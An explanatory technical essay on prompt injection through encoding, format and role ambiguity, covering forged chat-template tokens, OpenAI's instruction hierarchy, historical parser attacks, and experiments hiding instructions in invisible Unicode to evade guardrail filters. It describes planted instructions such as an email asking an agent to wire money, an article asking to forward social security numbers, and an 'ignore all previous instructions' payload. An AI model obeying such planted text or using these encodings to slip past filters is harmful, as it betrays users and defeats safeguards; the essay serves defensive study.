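# Prompt injection through ambiguous encodings, formats and message roles

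## How a model receives text, and where it has to guess

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues text and has been trained to follow instructions. The attacker tries to make the model act on a command by placing it in text that the software takes in as data, such as a web page or an email. An attack can do more harm when the model works as an agent, meaning that it can call tools to search an inbox, send a message, run code or make a payment. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications in every edition of its list since 2023, according to *SoK*, a classification of such attacks by Damianakis and Psounis (2026).

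Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive all their text as one sequence of numbers, whereas an email program keeps the sender's address, subject line and body in separate fields. The sequence can contain standing instructions from the company running the agent, the user's request, a stranger's email and the model's own earlier replies, and any part of it can influence what the model does next. Some injections are just firm or plausible requests. Others rely on the model misjudging what the characters are, which of them are structure rather than content, or who wrote them. An attacker who can supply text can often also supply the clues the model uses to judge these things.

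*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read the morning's email and deal with whatever is urgent. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking the agent to wire money to a given account. Software converts that message several times before any payment is made. At each conversion, the message carries explicit declarations about some things, and a program or the model has to infer the rest.

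### Bytes into characters

The email arrives as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An encoding is the rule that turns bytes into characters, and a well-formed email names its encoding in a header. Most modern text uses Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called its code point. The capital letter A, for example, is U+0041. UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode, represents each code point with one to four bytes. If the header is missing or wrong, the receiving program has to guess the encoding, and not all programs make the same guess.

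*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, accidentally showed how software can guess a file's encoding wrong. The post linked to a 51-byte text file. Some readers opened it and saw empty square brackets, while others saw a row of accented letters and boxes. One commenter explained that the second group's software had guessed an older Windows encoding instead of UTF-8. When the commenter opened the file in three browsers on the same Mac, Chrome and Safari showed the brackets and Firefox showed the letters and boxes.

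The file contains the consecutive bytes 243, 160, 129, 140. In UTF-8, these four bytes form a single code point, U+E004C, an invisible character that still reaches a model. In the Windows encoding, each byte stands alone, so 243 becomes ó and 140 becomes Œ. Nothing in the bytes shows which reading the sender meant.

Text can still be ambiguous after it is decoded correctly. The letter é can be represented as one code point (U+00E9) or as a plain e (U+0065) followed by a separate accent (U+0301). The two versions look the same on screen, but a program that compares code points treats them as different strings.

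### A document into a passage of text

Many emails contain both a plain-text version and an HTML version (HTML is the markup language of web pages), and some also have attachments. The sender labels the two versions as alternatives, but nothing ensures that their contents match. The agent's mail tool has to pick one, strip out the markup, and decide how to handle HTML comments, image descriptions and white text on a white background. It may also try to find where the new message ends and the quoted thread begins, but email has no reliable marker for that boundary.

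The tool then wraps the result for the model, often in JSON, a notation that labels each item and encloses its text in quotation marks. This marks where the sender, subject and body each begin and end, as long as the tool escapes any quotation mark inside the body. Escaping flags the mark as part of the text rather than the end of it, but not every tool does this. Edelman and colleagues allowed unescaped text in one of their experiments, and acknowledge that this gives the attacker more freedom than usual, since a tool can filter or escape certain characters.

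Escaping lets a conventional program, such as a JSON parser, compute where the body ends by a fixed rule. A language model receives the quotation marks and backslashes as more text and has to infer where the body ends.

### Characters into tokens

A model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, commonly of around 100,000 entries. For ordinary prose, this step involves no guessing, because a given tokenizer configuration always turns the same characters into the same numbers.

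Reserved tokens are the exception. Developers set aside some numbers for the serving software alone, for instance to mark where a message begins, and text from a user or a web page should never produce them. But each reserved token also has a written form, a short string of letters and punctuation, so that engineers can type it and read it in logs. If that string appears in an email, the tokenizer can either convert it to the reserved number or split it like any other text.

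Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows both outcomes for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, using the string that marks the start of the assistant's turn. By default, Hugging Face's transformers library, common software for running open models, converts this string into one token, number 32001, which is the genuine marker. With an option added to the library in August 2023, the same string becomes six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958) for the punctuation and pieces of the word "assistant", so the model receives a phrase that only resembles the marker. A person looking at the text could not tell the two cases apart.

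Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default behaviour to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. According to Willison, many implementations fail to distinguish the two cases. He expected the library's own function for assembling conversations to handle the problem, but wanted confirmation.

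### Messages into one stream

The agent's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, and a set of rules called the chat template converts this list into one sequence of tokens. The template surrounds each message with role markers. Typically, a reserved start token and the name of the role, written as an ordinary word, come before the content, and a reserved end token comes after it.

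A role is the declared source of a message. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever operates the service), user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (the model's working before a reply) and tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, splits the system role, keeping "system" for OpenAI and adding "developer" for businesses that build on its models. The stranger's email enters the stream inside a tool message because a tool fetched it.

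Under OpenAI's scheme, the application always sets the role, not the model, so the role reliably shows how text arrived but less reliably shows who wrote it. OpenAI describes the user role as holding input from end users but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can submit assistant messages that no assistant generated. A single tool message can also combine the tool's own report with text written by someone else, as when the agent opens an email.

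In principle, a model can easily find the declared role by looking back to the latest reserved token and reading the role name beside it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) could do this with two layers. But training doesn't require a model to use this method. In ordinary conversations, user messages and tool output differ in wording and layout, so these cues predict the role nearly as well as the marker does. A model that relies on these cues will do well until someone writes text to exploit it, for example with forged role markers made of ordinary characters.

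The last conversion turns tokens into an action. The model generates a message addressed to a tool, the application runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model continues. If the model has mistaken the stranger's sentence for the user's, its next message may call the payment tool. None of the message fields OpenAI lists records which earlier text prompted the message.

### Encoding, format and role

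So far, the email has involved three kinds of ambiguity. Encoding ambiguity is about which code points the bytes stand for, and whether two strings that look alike are the same string. Format ambiguity is about which characters are content and which are structure, whether in HTML, JSON or a chat template. Role ambiguity is about who is speaking.

Questions of encoding, format and role arise in different places. Conventional software resolves most questions of encoding before the model receives anything, although a model may also recover meaning from characters that the software passed along without interpreting them. Questions of format come up both in the parser and in the model. The application declares the role of each message, but the model has to infer it again from the stream it receives. One attack can involve more than one of these questions. For example, a forged marker in an email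 raises the question of whether the string is a boundary, which is a question of format. Mistaking it for a boundary then leads to a mistake about role, because everything after it seems to come from someone else.

### Who may give instructions

Early chat models followed instructions without any training in which ones to follow. Developers responded with the instruction hierarchy, a trained rule that ranks instructions by source: system text outranks user text, and tool output has no authority to command. OpenAI calls its version the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from the company, developers and users conflict. The October 2025 text of the Model Spec has these levels, from the highest down:

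| Level | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone; no message can override them |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through system messages |
| Developer | Developer messages, and defaults in the Spec that developers can change |
| User | User messages, and defaults in the Spec that users can change |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, which context alone can override |
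| No authority | Assistant and tool messages; quoted or untrusted text, images and audio in any other message |

The model first gathers candidate instructions, which can come only from the Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It then discards any candidate that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. It should not treat any other text, including quoted text and tool output, as instructions unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it, as a user does by saying "follow the steps on this page".

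The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, required models to treat quoted text, file attachments, tool outputs, and anything in YAML, JSON or XML (three notations for structured data) as information, not as instructions to follow. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes the passage that sets this rule.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the chain of command among the updated parts, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The 2025 rule on untrusted text is therefore probably a good guide to the present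 one, though the exact wording may have changed.

Two of the changes that thezvi lists are relevant to prompt injection. Manipulation by third parties is now its own category of risk, whereas the older text treated it as one way for a model to end up with the wrong goal. The principle of controlling side effects has also moved from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. The 2025 text relies on that principle when the origin of an instruction is unclear.

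In OpenAI's example of such a case, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The article isn't in quotation marks, so by its form the request is part of the user's message and has the user's full authority. OpenAI says the model should draft the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

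The example also shows that the hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, works only if the model can identify the source. The model has to check the stream to decide whether something is "unquoted plain text in a user message". If it gets the boundary or the speaker wrong, it can apply the ranking correctly and still obey the attacker. OpenAI describes the Spec as an aim that its models do not yet fully meet, and Infobae reports the same caution for the 2026 revision.

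### Kinds of attack, and two tests

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message and $d$ the data, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The attacker inserts a text $x$ of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$. If $x$ goes into $u$, the injection is direct, and the attacker is normally the person at the keyboard. If it goes into $d$, the injection is indirect, and the attacker is an outsider who has planted it in something the model will read, as with the email. Either way the attacker is looking for the text that comes closest to

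$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}]$$

Here $R$ is the model's response, $O$ is what the attacker wants, and JUDGE is a fixed test of whether $R$ achieves $O$ in violation of the rules in force. Experiments estimate that probability for particular texts and report it as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. No experiment can try every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ texts of 50 tokens.

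The pasted article fits this scheme awkwardly. The injection is direct because the article is in the user's message, but an outsider wrote the article and the user is the victim. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a ranking of channels from several vendors' documents, in which text quoted inside a user message ranks lowest, along with web pages and tool outputs. They describe the ranking as a summary and not a standard, and vendors disagree about some entries, notably the assistant's own earlier turns.

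Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though many attacks do both and people often use the two words interchangeably. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model has learned to refuse, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. For example, making a translation tool write code is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. Getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, since there are no trusted instructions to override.

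Two sets of tests recur in research on indirect injection. AgentDojo (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) places an agent in simulated settings such as an office workspace, gives it a user's task and plants an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. InjecAgent (Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, 2024) consists of 1,054 cases in which a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction. It measures how often the agent then makes the tool calls the attacker wanted, which either harm the user directly or send private data to the attacker.

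Damianakis and Psounis sorted thousands of attack texts by how attackers had constructed them, and found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only some of these methods. Scores on tests of this kind therefore need some care to interpret.

### Two proposed remedies

Canonicalisation means converting every equivalent form of an input to one standard form before any program checks or uses it. Unicode defines such a procedure, called normalisation, which can convert both spellings of é to the single code point U+00E9 so that they compare as equal. For the email, canonicalisation could also mean decoding the body to UTF-8 and reducing its HTML and plain-text versions to one agreed text.

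Channel separation means sending instructions and data by separate paths that the content of the data cannot change. For example, a program can send a database a command with a blank in it, then send a visitor's text separately to fill the blank, and the database never reads that text as part of the command. For an agent, the user's request and a stranger's email would travel by separate paths, and nothing written in the email could move it to the request's path.

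## The theory: why guessing from attacker-written text is unsafe

Conventional software interpreted untrusted text, and sometimes guessed how to read it, long before language models existed. Its failures are easier to analyse than a model's because engineers can find the exact step where two programs read the same bytes differently.

### Two readings of the same bytes

In October 2000, outsiders could run programs on many websites' servers by requesting a specially written address. The servers ran Microsoft's Internet Information Server (IIS), which was supposed to open files only in the site's own folders. In an address, two dots and a slash mean "go up one level", and IIS rejected addresses that used them to leave those folders. *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (CERT Coordination Center, 2000) describes how attackers could get past this check by writing the address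 with certain Unicode characters.

The attack used overlong forms, which are UTF-8 encodings with more bytes than the character needs. A slash is code point 47, which fits in one byte. UTF-8 also has a two-byte form for larger numbers, and a careless decoder accepts a small number padded with zeros to fill it, much as a person reads 047 as 47. IIS's check didn't recognise the padded slash, but its decoder later turned it into a real one. The security researcher rain forest puppy (2000) tried 65,535 two-byte combinations on a test server and found two that worked, the overlong forms of the slash and backslash. The researcher concluded that IIS seemed to decode the address after checking the path.

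According to Microsoft (2000), a patch it had issued in August for a related flaw also closed this one. Microsoft attributed the August flaw to "a canonicalization error". Kuhn (2001), in *Unicode 3.1 and contradictions*, described the problem more generally as a program checking one representation of a text and interpreting another. Kuhn's "golden rule" was that only one byte sequence should be able to produce each character. The Unicode Consortium changed the definition of UTF-8 to forbid software from interpreting overlong forms. The change was urgent because a widespread virus used an overlong form against web servers in 2001, according to Yergeau (2003) in *UTF-8*, the internet standard for the encoding.

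Unlike IIS, which applied a lax rule, Internet Explorer sometimes guessed a page's encoding. In 2005, Google's error page for a missing address repeated that address, so an attacker could put text on a Google page by getting a victim to follow a link. Google escaped the angle brackets and apostrophes that such attacks normally need, but it didn't declare the page's encoding. *XSS vulnerabilities in Google.com* (Amit, 2005) showed how to exploit this omission with UTF-7, an old encoding that can represent an angle bracket using only letters and a few harmless symbols. If Internet Explorer was set to choose encodings automatically and found a UTF-7 string in the first 4,096 characters of a page with no declared encoding, it read the whole page as UTF-7. The attacker's text then became a script that ran as part of Google's site.

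So the attacker supplied both the disguised script and the evidence that made the browser decode it. Google fixed the flaw within about two weeks by declaring the encoding, so the browser no longer had to guess. WHATWG's *Encoding*, the standard that browsers now follow, omits UTF-7 and forbids browsers to support any encoding it doesn't list. Browsers can still guess among the remaining encodings when a page declares none, and Sonar's *Encoding Differentials* describes this guessing as very useful to attackers.

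Guessing a file's format causes the same problem. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing* describes a server that accepts an uploaded file as an image, while a browser treats it as HTML and runs any script inside.

### The confused deputy

In the Google and IIS attacks, an outsider's text gained someone else's authority. The script ran in the victim's browser as if it came from Google, and the program ran with the permissions of the web server's account. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority.

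The name "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as "a nearly true story". Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write to the system's billing file so that it could record charges. It also let users name a file for debugging output. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user chose the billing file for that output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

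The compiler at Tymshare had authority from both the user and the system, and the access check didn't distinguish between them. The failure didn't involve misreading any bytes. Similarly, an email agent may have the user's permission to make payments while it reads a stranger's message. A payment tool that only checks whether the agent may pay will approve a transfer the stranger requests. A language model can also fail by mistaking the stranger for the user.

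### When a standard form is enough

Canonicalisation looks like the natural cure for parser disagreement, meaning two components reading the same bytes differently. Whether it works depends on a condition that is easy to state. Let $x$ be the text as received, $c(x)$ its standard form, and $g$ the program that finally interprets it. Suppose a check inspects $c(x)$, and suppose the check is right about standard forms, so that $g$ does nothing harmful with any standard form that passes. The check then protects $g$ if either of these holds:

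- $g$ receives $c(x)$ and never $x$ itself.
- $g$ receives $x$, and $g(x) = g(c(x))$ for every $x$.

A passed check establishes only that $g(c(x))$ is harmless. If the software gives $g$ the original text, the result is $g(x)$, and the guarantee carries over only if the two results agree. They must agree for every $x$, because the attacker chooses $x$ and may need only one exception.

Google's fix in effect gave the browser $c(x)$, because once the page declared its encoding, the browser read the same characters that Google had escaped. According to Lewis (2014), in *Web application Unicode character transforms*, attackers defeated Microsoft's fix for IIS in 2001 because IIS decoded the address again after the security check. They encoded the slash and then encoded the result. The first decoding left an encoded slash, which passed the check, and the second turned it into a real one. IIS was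 now checking a decoded address and passing that same address on, but the check didn't account for the second decoding. A standard form is safe only if the interpreter won't decode it further in a way that the check ignores.

For a parser with a written specification, engineers can establish all of this. A valid UTF-8 character takes at most four bytes, so a tester could feed a decoder all of the roughly 4.3 billion four-byte sequences and confirm that it never accepts an overlong form.

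A language model has no such specification. Software can easily meet the first condition by giving the model $c(x)$ and discarding $x$, but writing a correct check for standard forms is harder. A model may recover an instruction from a translation, a cipher, a misspelling or a hint spread over several paragraphs. This recovery works like the second decoding in IIS, and nobody can list every form in which an instruction could be hidden. A canonicaliser that reduced every phrasing of a command to one form would need to understand text about as well as the model does, so it would be another model reading attacker-written text.

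*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) similarly contrasts software that executes exactly what someone has written with models that act on inferred meaning. It recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until it is reclassified. That makes sense when decoding produces a new text that a program can inspect, but if the model decodes the content internally, there may be no such text. Canonicalisation is worth doing because it can control which characters reach the model, but it therefore can't determine how the model will interpret them.

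### Weighing evidence about the speaker

Even when the characters are unambiguous, the model still has to work out who is speaking. One way to think about this is as weighing clues. If the clues $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a passage came from the user and not from a tool:

$$\frac{P(\text{user} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{tool} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{user})}{P(e_i \mid \text{tool})}$$

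The numbers below are invented for illustration. An attacker's email contains a sentence written to sound like the user, and the sentence reaches the model with a correct tool label. The model treats that label as 1,000 times likelier to appear on tool output than on a user's message.

| Clue | Ratio, user to tool | Odds so far, user to tool |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 |
| Correct tool label | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
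| Direct request for an action | 20 to 1 | 1 to 50 |
| Mentions "my account" and "my inbox" | 10 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Casual typing with no formatting | 5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Comes after what looks like the end of a tool result | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The model ends up about 91% confident that the user is speaking, although the label was correct and the model took it into account.

Ratios that suit ordinary conversations are wrong when someone is trying to imitate the user. A competent imitator produces user-like wording about as often as the user does, so the true ratio for each wording clue is close to 1 to 1, and the clue should count for almost nothing, however reliable it was in the training data. The label's ratio, in contrast, gives the label too little weight. If only the application can write reserved tokens, and it labels messages correctly, a tool label never appears on a message the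 user sent. The ratio should therefore be 0, and multiplying 0 by 20, 10, 5 and 10 still gives 0.

### A network that tracks roles correctly

The two-layer network mentioned earlier, which Edelman and colleagues constructed in October 2026, shows that role perception is not hard to build. Each layer has one attention head, a component that lets a token collect information from itself and earlier tokens. Language models may still be unable to treat the label as decisive. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a prediction by Charles Ye and colleagues that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception.

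In the first layer, each token attends to the token immediately before it and records whether that token was a genuine start marker. In the second, the head attends most strongly to the most recent "user" or "tool" with a genuine start marker directly before it, and outputs +1 for user or −1 for tool. The word "user" in the middle of an email doesn't qualify, because no genuine start marker directly precedes it. Edelman and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, the score has the correct sign throughout every reply, in any conversation up to a chosen maximum length, whatever the attacker writes. The proof assumes that reserved tokens can't occur inside message content. The network needs only 12 numbers to represent each token.

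Different weights turn the same network into one that follows a worse rule. Edelman and colleagues compare three rules on clean conversations and on three kinds of injection. The attacker can imitate the user's wording, forge the markers in ordinary characters, or do both:

| How the network finds the role | Clean | Imitated wording | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From wording | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
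| From markers, genuine or forged | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| From genuine markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The results for wording hold with high probability, under conditions on how distinctive the wording is, while those for markers hold always.

A setting, $\eta$, controls how much forged markers count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as genuine ones). If a conversation contains no forged markers, every value of $\eta$ produces the same internal states and role scores, so training on such conversations does not push the network toward the safe value. The failure is therefore one of learning, which fits what Edelman and colleagues found when they tried forged markers on commercial models. They do not prove that training would arrive at any particular rule.

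The correct rule also tolerates some attention to wording. Suppose the network gives weight $w$ to the marker and $1-w$ to the wording. Let $M$ be the largest size, ignoring sign, of the logarithm of any one token's user-to-tool ratio. The role stays correct whenever

$$w > \frac{2M}{1+2M}$$

If no token is more than 20 times more likely from one source than from the other, $M = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$, and any weight $w$ above about 0.86 is safe. The odds example had no safe weight because it multiplied its clues together, so an attacker could outweigh any $w$ by adding more of them. This network averages its clues, which limits the effect of user-like wording however much of it the attacker adds.

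### Measuring separation

Identifying the speaker matters only if it changes what the model does. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this without looking inside the model. They treat a model $g$ as a function of two inputs, an instruction $s$ and some data $d$, which returns a probability distribution over replies. They then insert a short extra task $x$, the probe, into one input or the other:

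$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions are, and the score averages this difference over examples drawn from $p$. A model that simply joins its inputs scores 0, since it receives $s+x+d$ either way. With a chat template, the two cases differ only in whether the probe comes before or after the boundary between the messages, so the score measures how much that boundary affects the reply.

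Nobody can calculate the formal score directly for a real model, because there are too many possible replies, so Zverev and colleagues instead use probes with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a product review, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is how often the model doesn't answer a probe in the data, counting only probes it answers when they are in the instruction. It is also stricter than the formal score, which counts any difference in behaviour, even one in the wrong direction.

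On 9,160 such cases, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered nearly four-fifths of the probes it should have treated as data. Telling it which part was data raised its score to 95.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of probes they answered correctly as instructions from 67.8% to 50.0%. These models are old, but the measure is still useful, and *ASIDE* (2025) used it to test a change in model architecture.

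The low scores are partly due to the test's design. The models had no separate input for data, so Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user message, and developers train models to do what users ask. A model could also score 95% and still be easy to hijack. The score is an average over harmless questions from a fixed set, whereas an attacker looks for the one text that works best.

### Is it like SQL injection?

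In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the popular comparison between the two is dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so a parameterised query, which is a command with a blank for the visitor's text, stops SQL injection at its root. In David C's account, a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" that makes no such distinction and only ever predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. David C therefore sees "a good chance" that engineers will never fully fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection.

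The NCSC argument is too strong as a claim about what networks can compute. A model produces its output by predicting the next token, but that doesn't stop it from first working out who wrote each passage. Edelman and colleagues' network does this with two layers, though their proof requires a genuine marker between the trusted and untrusted text. David C defines prompt injection as what happens when developers join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt. Such a prompt may have no marker between the two, and then the NCSC argument holds. The argument is weaker for an agent that receives tool results in separate messages surrounded by reserved tokens.

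The pessimistic conclusion still seems right to methodical engineers for a different reason, which is that a guarantee needs something they can inspect. They can read the database code that keeps a parameter separate from a command. They can't yet read a large model's weights and confirm that it uses only genuine markers. Good behaviour on ordinary conversations doesn't confirm this either, because a model that also accepts forged ones could behave the same way.

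Correct role tracking also wouldn't be enough. An agent that handles urgent email must let the email affect what it does, whereas a database never needs a customer's surname to decide which command to run. A stranger can send a convincing false invoice without pretending to be the user, and the agent could correctly label the invoice as tool output and still pay it.

David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do, with ordinary code outside the model. One rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. At Tymshare, a similar rule would have made the compiler write the debugging file with the user's permissions, so the attack on the billing file would have failed. Under this rule, an email agent would lose access to the payment tool while handling a stranger's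 message. That would protect the user even if the model misjudged who was speaking, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email.

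## Experiments with invisible and unusual encodings

A language model can sometimes read text that a person can't see and a security filter can't interpret. For an injection to succeed, the model must both decode the hidden text and obey it, and it may decode the text without obeying it. Some published success rates mostly reflect decoding, so they can make the risk of injection look higher or lower than it is.

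### How the characters work

The invisible code point in the Language Log file, U+E004C, is a tag character. Unicode's block of 128 tag positions, U+E0000 to U+E007F, mirrors ASCII, the old 128-character set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to an ASCII code point gives its tag counterpart, so L (U+004C) becomes U+E004C. Any plain English sentence therefore has an invisible copy of the same length, and subtracting E0000 from each code point recovers the original.

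Almost no font displays tag characters, but most software keeps them. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, recovered a hidden message intact from Gmail, Outlook, Word, Google Docs, Slack and text exported from a PDF, but not from posts on X.

Two other invisible characters, the zero-width space (U+200B) and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), can carry text in binary. One stands for 0 and the other for 1, and eight of them encode one letter, so the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96 invisible ones. Unicode doesn't connect these two characters with letters, so a reader has to know the code or work it out.

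Variation selectors are 256 code points that choose how the preceding character looks, for example by turning a plain tick into a coloured emoji. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a row of selectors can store any text. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the tokenizers of several well-known models turn most selectors into three or four tokens each, so the models do receive them.

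Homoglyphs are visible letters that look alike but that a program treats as different characters, such as the Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the Latin a (U+0061). They do not add a second message to the text.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting code points in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these code points, 130 had no visible effect.

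### Getting past a filter

Developers often place a filter in front of a model to block suspicious text. A simple filter searches for known phrases, and any of these encodings prevents a match. Many newer filters are small language models trained to classify text. They learn from the tokens of ordinary writing, but a disguised word produces different tokens.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measures how look-alike characters affect a classifier that detects AI-written text. Swapping 5% of the characters for look-alikes, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. Swapping 20% let 41% escape, and further swaps barely increased that share. This is probably because look-alikes turn common tokens into rare ones that the classifier has learned little about.

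In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six filters made to catch injections and jailbreaks, including products from Microsoft and Meta. They disguised 476 injection prompts in 12 ways. Text stored in variation selectors after an emoji got past the filters every time, and text in tag characters did so 90% of the time. The second version of Protect AI's filter missed only 20% of the disguised prompts on average, but it did badly against both of these methods.

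Hackett and colleagues counted a success whenever a filter classified the text as harmless, whether or not a model would have followed it. This matters most for the emoji method, because a filter that receives only an emoji and some selectors has little to detect, but the attack still fails if the target model can't decode them either.

How much a model can understand depends on how the text is disguised. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small open models 300 harmful requests in plain text and in six altered forms. One form was Base64, which rewrites data using 64 letters, digits and symbols, and another combined emoji with leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

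| Form of the request | Replies that misunderstood it |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters added | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 65.6% |

The figure for invisible characters is low only because the request itself was still in ordinary letters, so the models could ignore the invisible ones. With Base64, models often said they had decoded the text and then answered something else. Mistral 7B responded to a request about SQL injection with a recipe for tomato sauce. An automated judge classified the replies and labeled them misunderstandings more often than a human checker did, so the highest figures may be too high.

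Larger models handle look-alike characters better, but their failures are hard to predict. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many of these characters but fail on some that people read easily, including one version of the digit 7 that Gemini could not identify.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) is the most systematic test of invisible instructions. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and machines can't, and Graves reversed the idea by hiding a message that only a machine could read. Each test was a trivia question with a known answer, plus hidden text instructing the model to give a different answer.

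Graves wrote 30 questions and hid the instruction either in tag characters or in zero-width binary. Each encoding came with four levels of help:

- no hint that the question contained anything hidden
- a system prompt saying that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction
- a system prompt with the complete decoding rules
- the complete rules, with the hidden text changed from a plain "Reply" to an order to ignore all previous instructions

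Graves tested nine versions of each question, using two encodings at four levels each and a control with nothing hidden, for a total of 270 cases. Graves ran these on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times each, which produced 8,308 replies. A reply counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

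The tool made the largest difference. These rates average over both encodings and all four levels of help:

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Graves also gives a ranking labelled as covering only runs with the tool, in which Sonnet 4 scores 47.4% and GPT-5.2 10.3%. These scores are close to the averages of the two columns above, so the label is probably wrong.

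The tool helps because a program can easily convert a long run of zero-width characters into letters, which is laborious for a language model to do on its own. When the tool was available, the compliant models typically wrote a few lines of Python to do the conversion.

But with the tool and no hint, compliance ranged from only 0% to 11%, and with neither, no model exceeded 1.1%. The high averages come from the hinted conditions, where the system prompt told the model that a hidden instruction existed. An outsider who can only plant text in an email or a web page can't write the system prompt, so Graves uses the hinted results to measure whether models can decode the text, and the unhinted ones to measure whether they follow it spontaneously.

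The scores probably understate how often models decoded the hidden instruction. A model that decoded the instruction, mentioned it and gave both answers did not count as compliant. Long replies also caused errors in the automatic grading. On control questions with nothing hidden, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool, a drop Graves attributes mainly to these grading errors.

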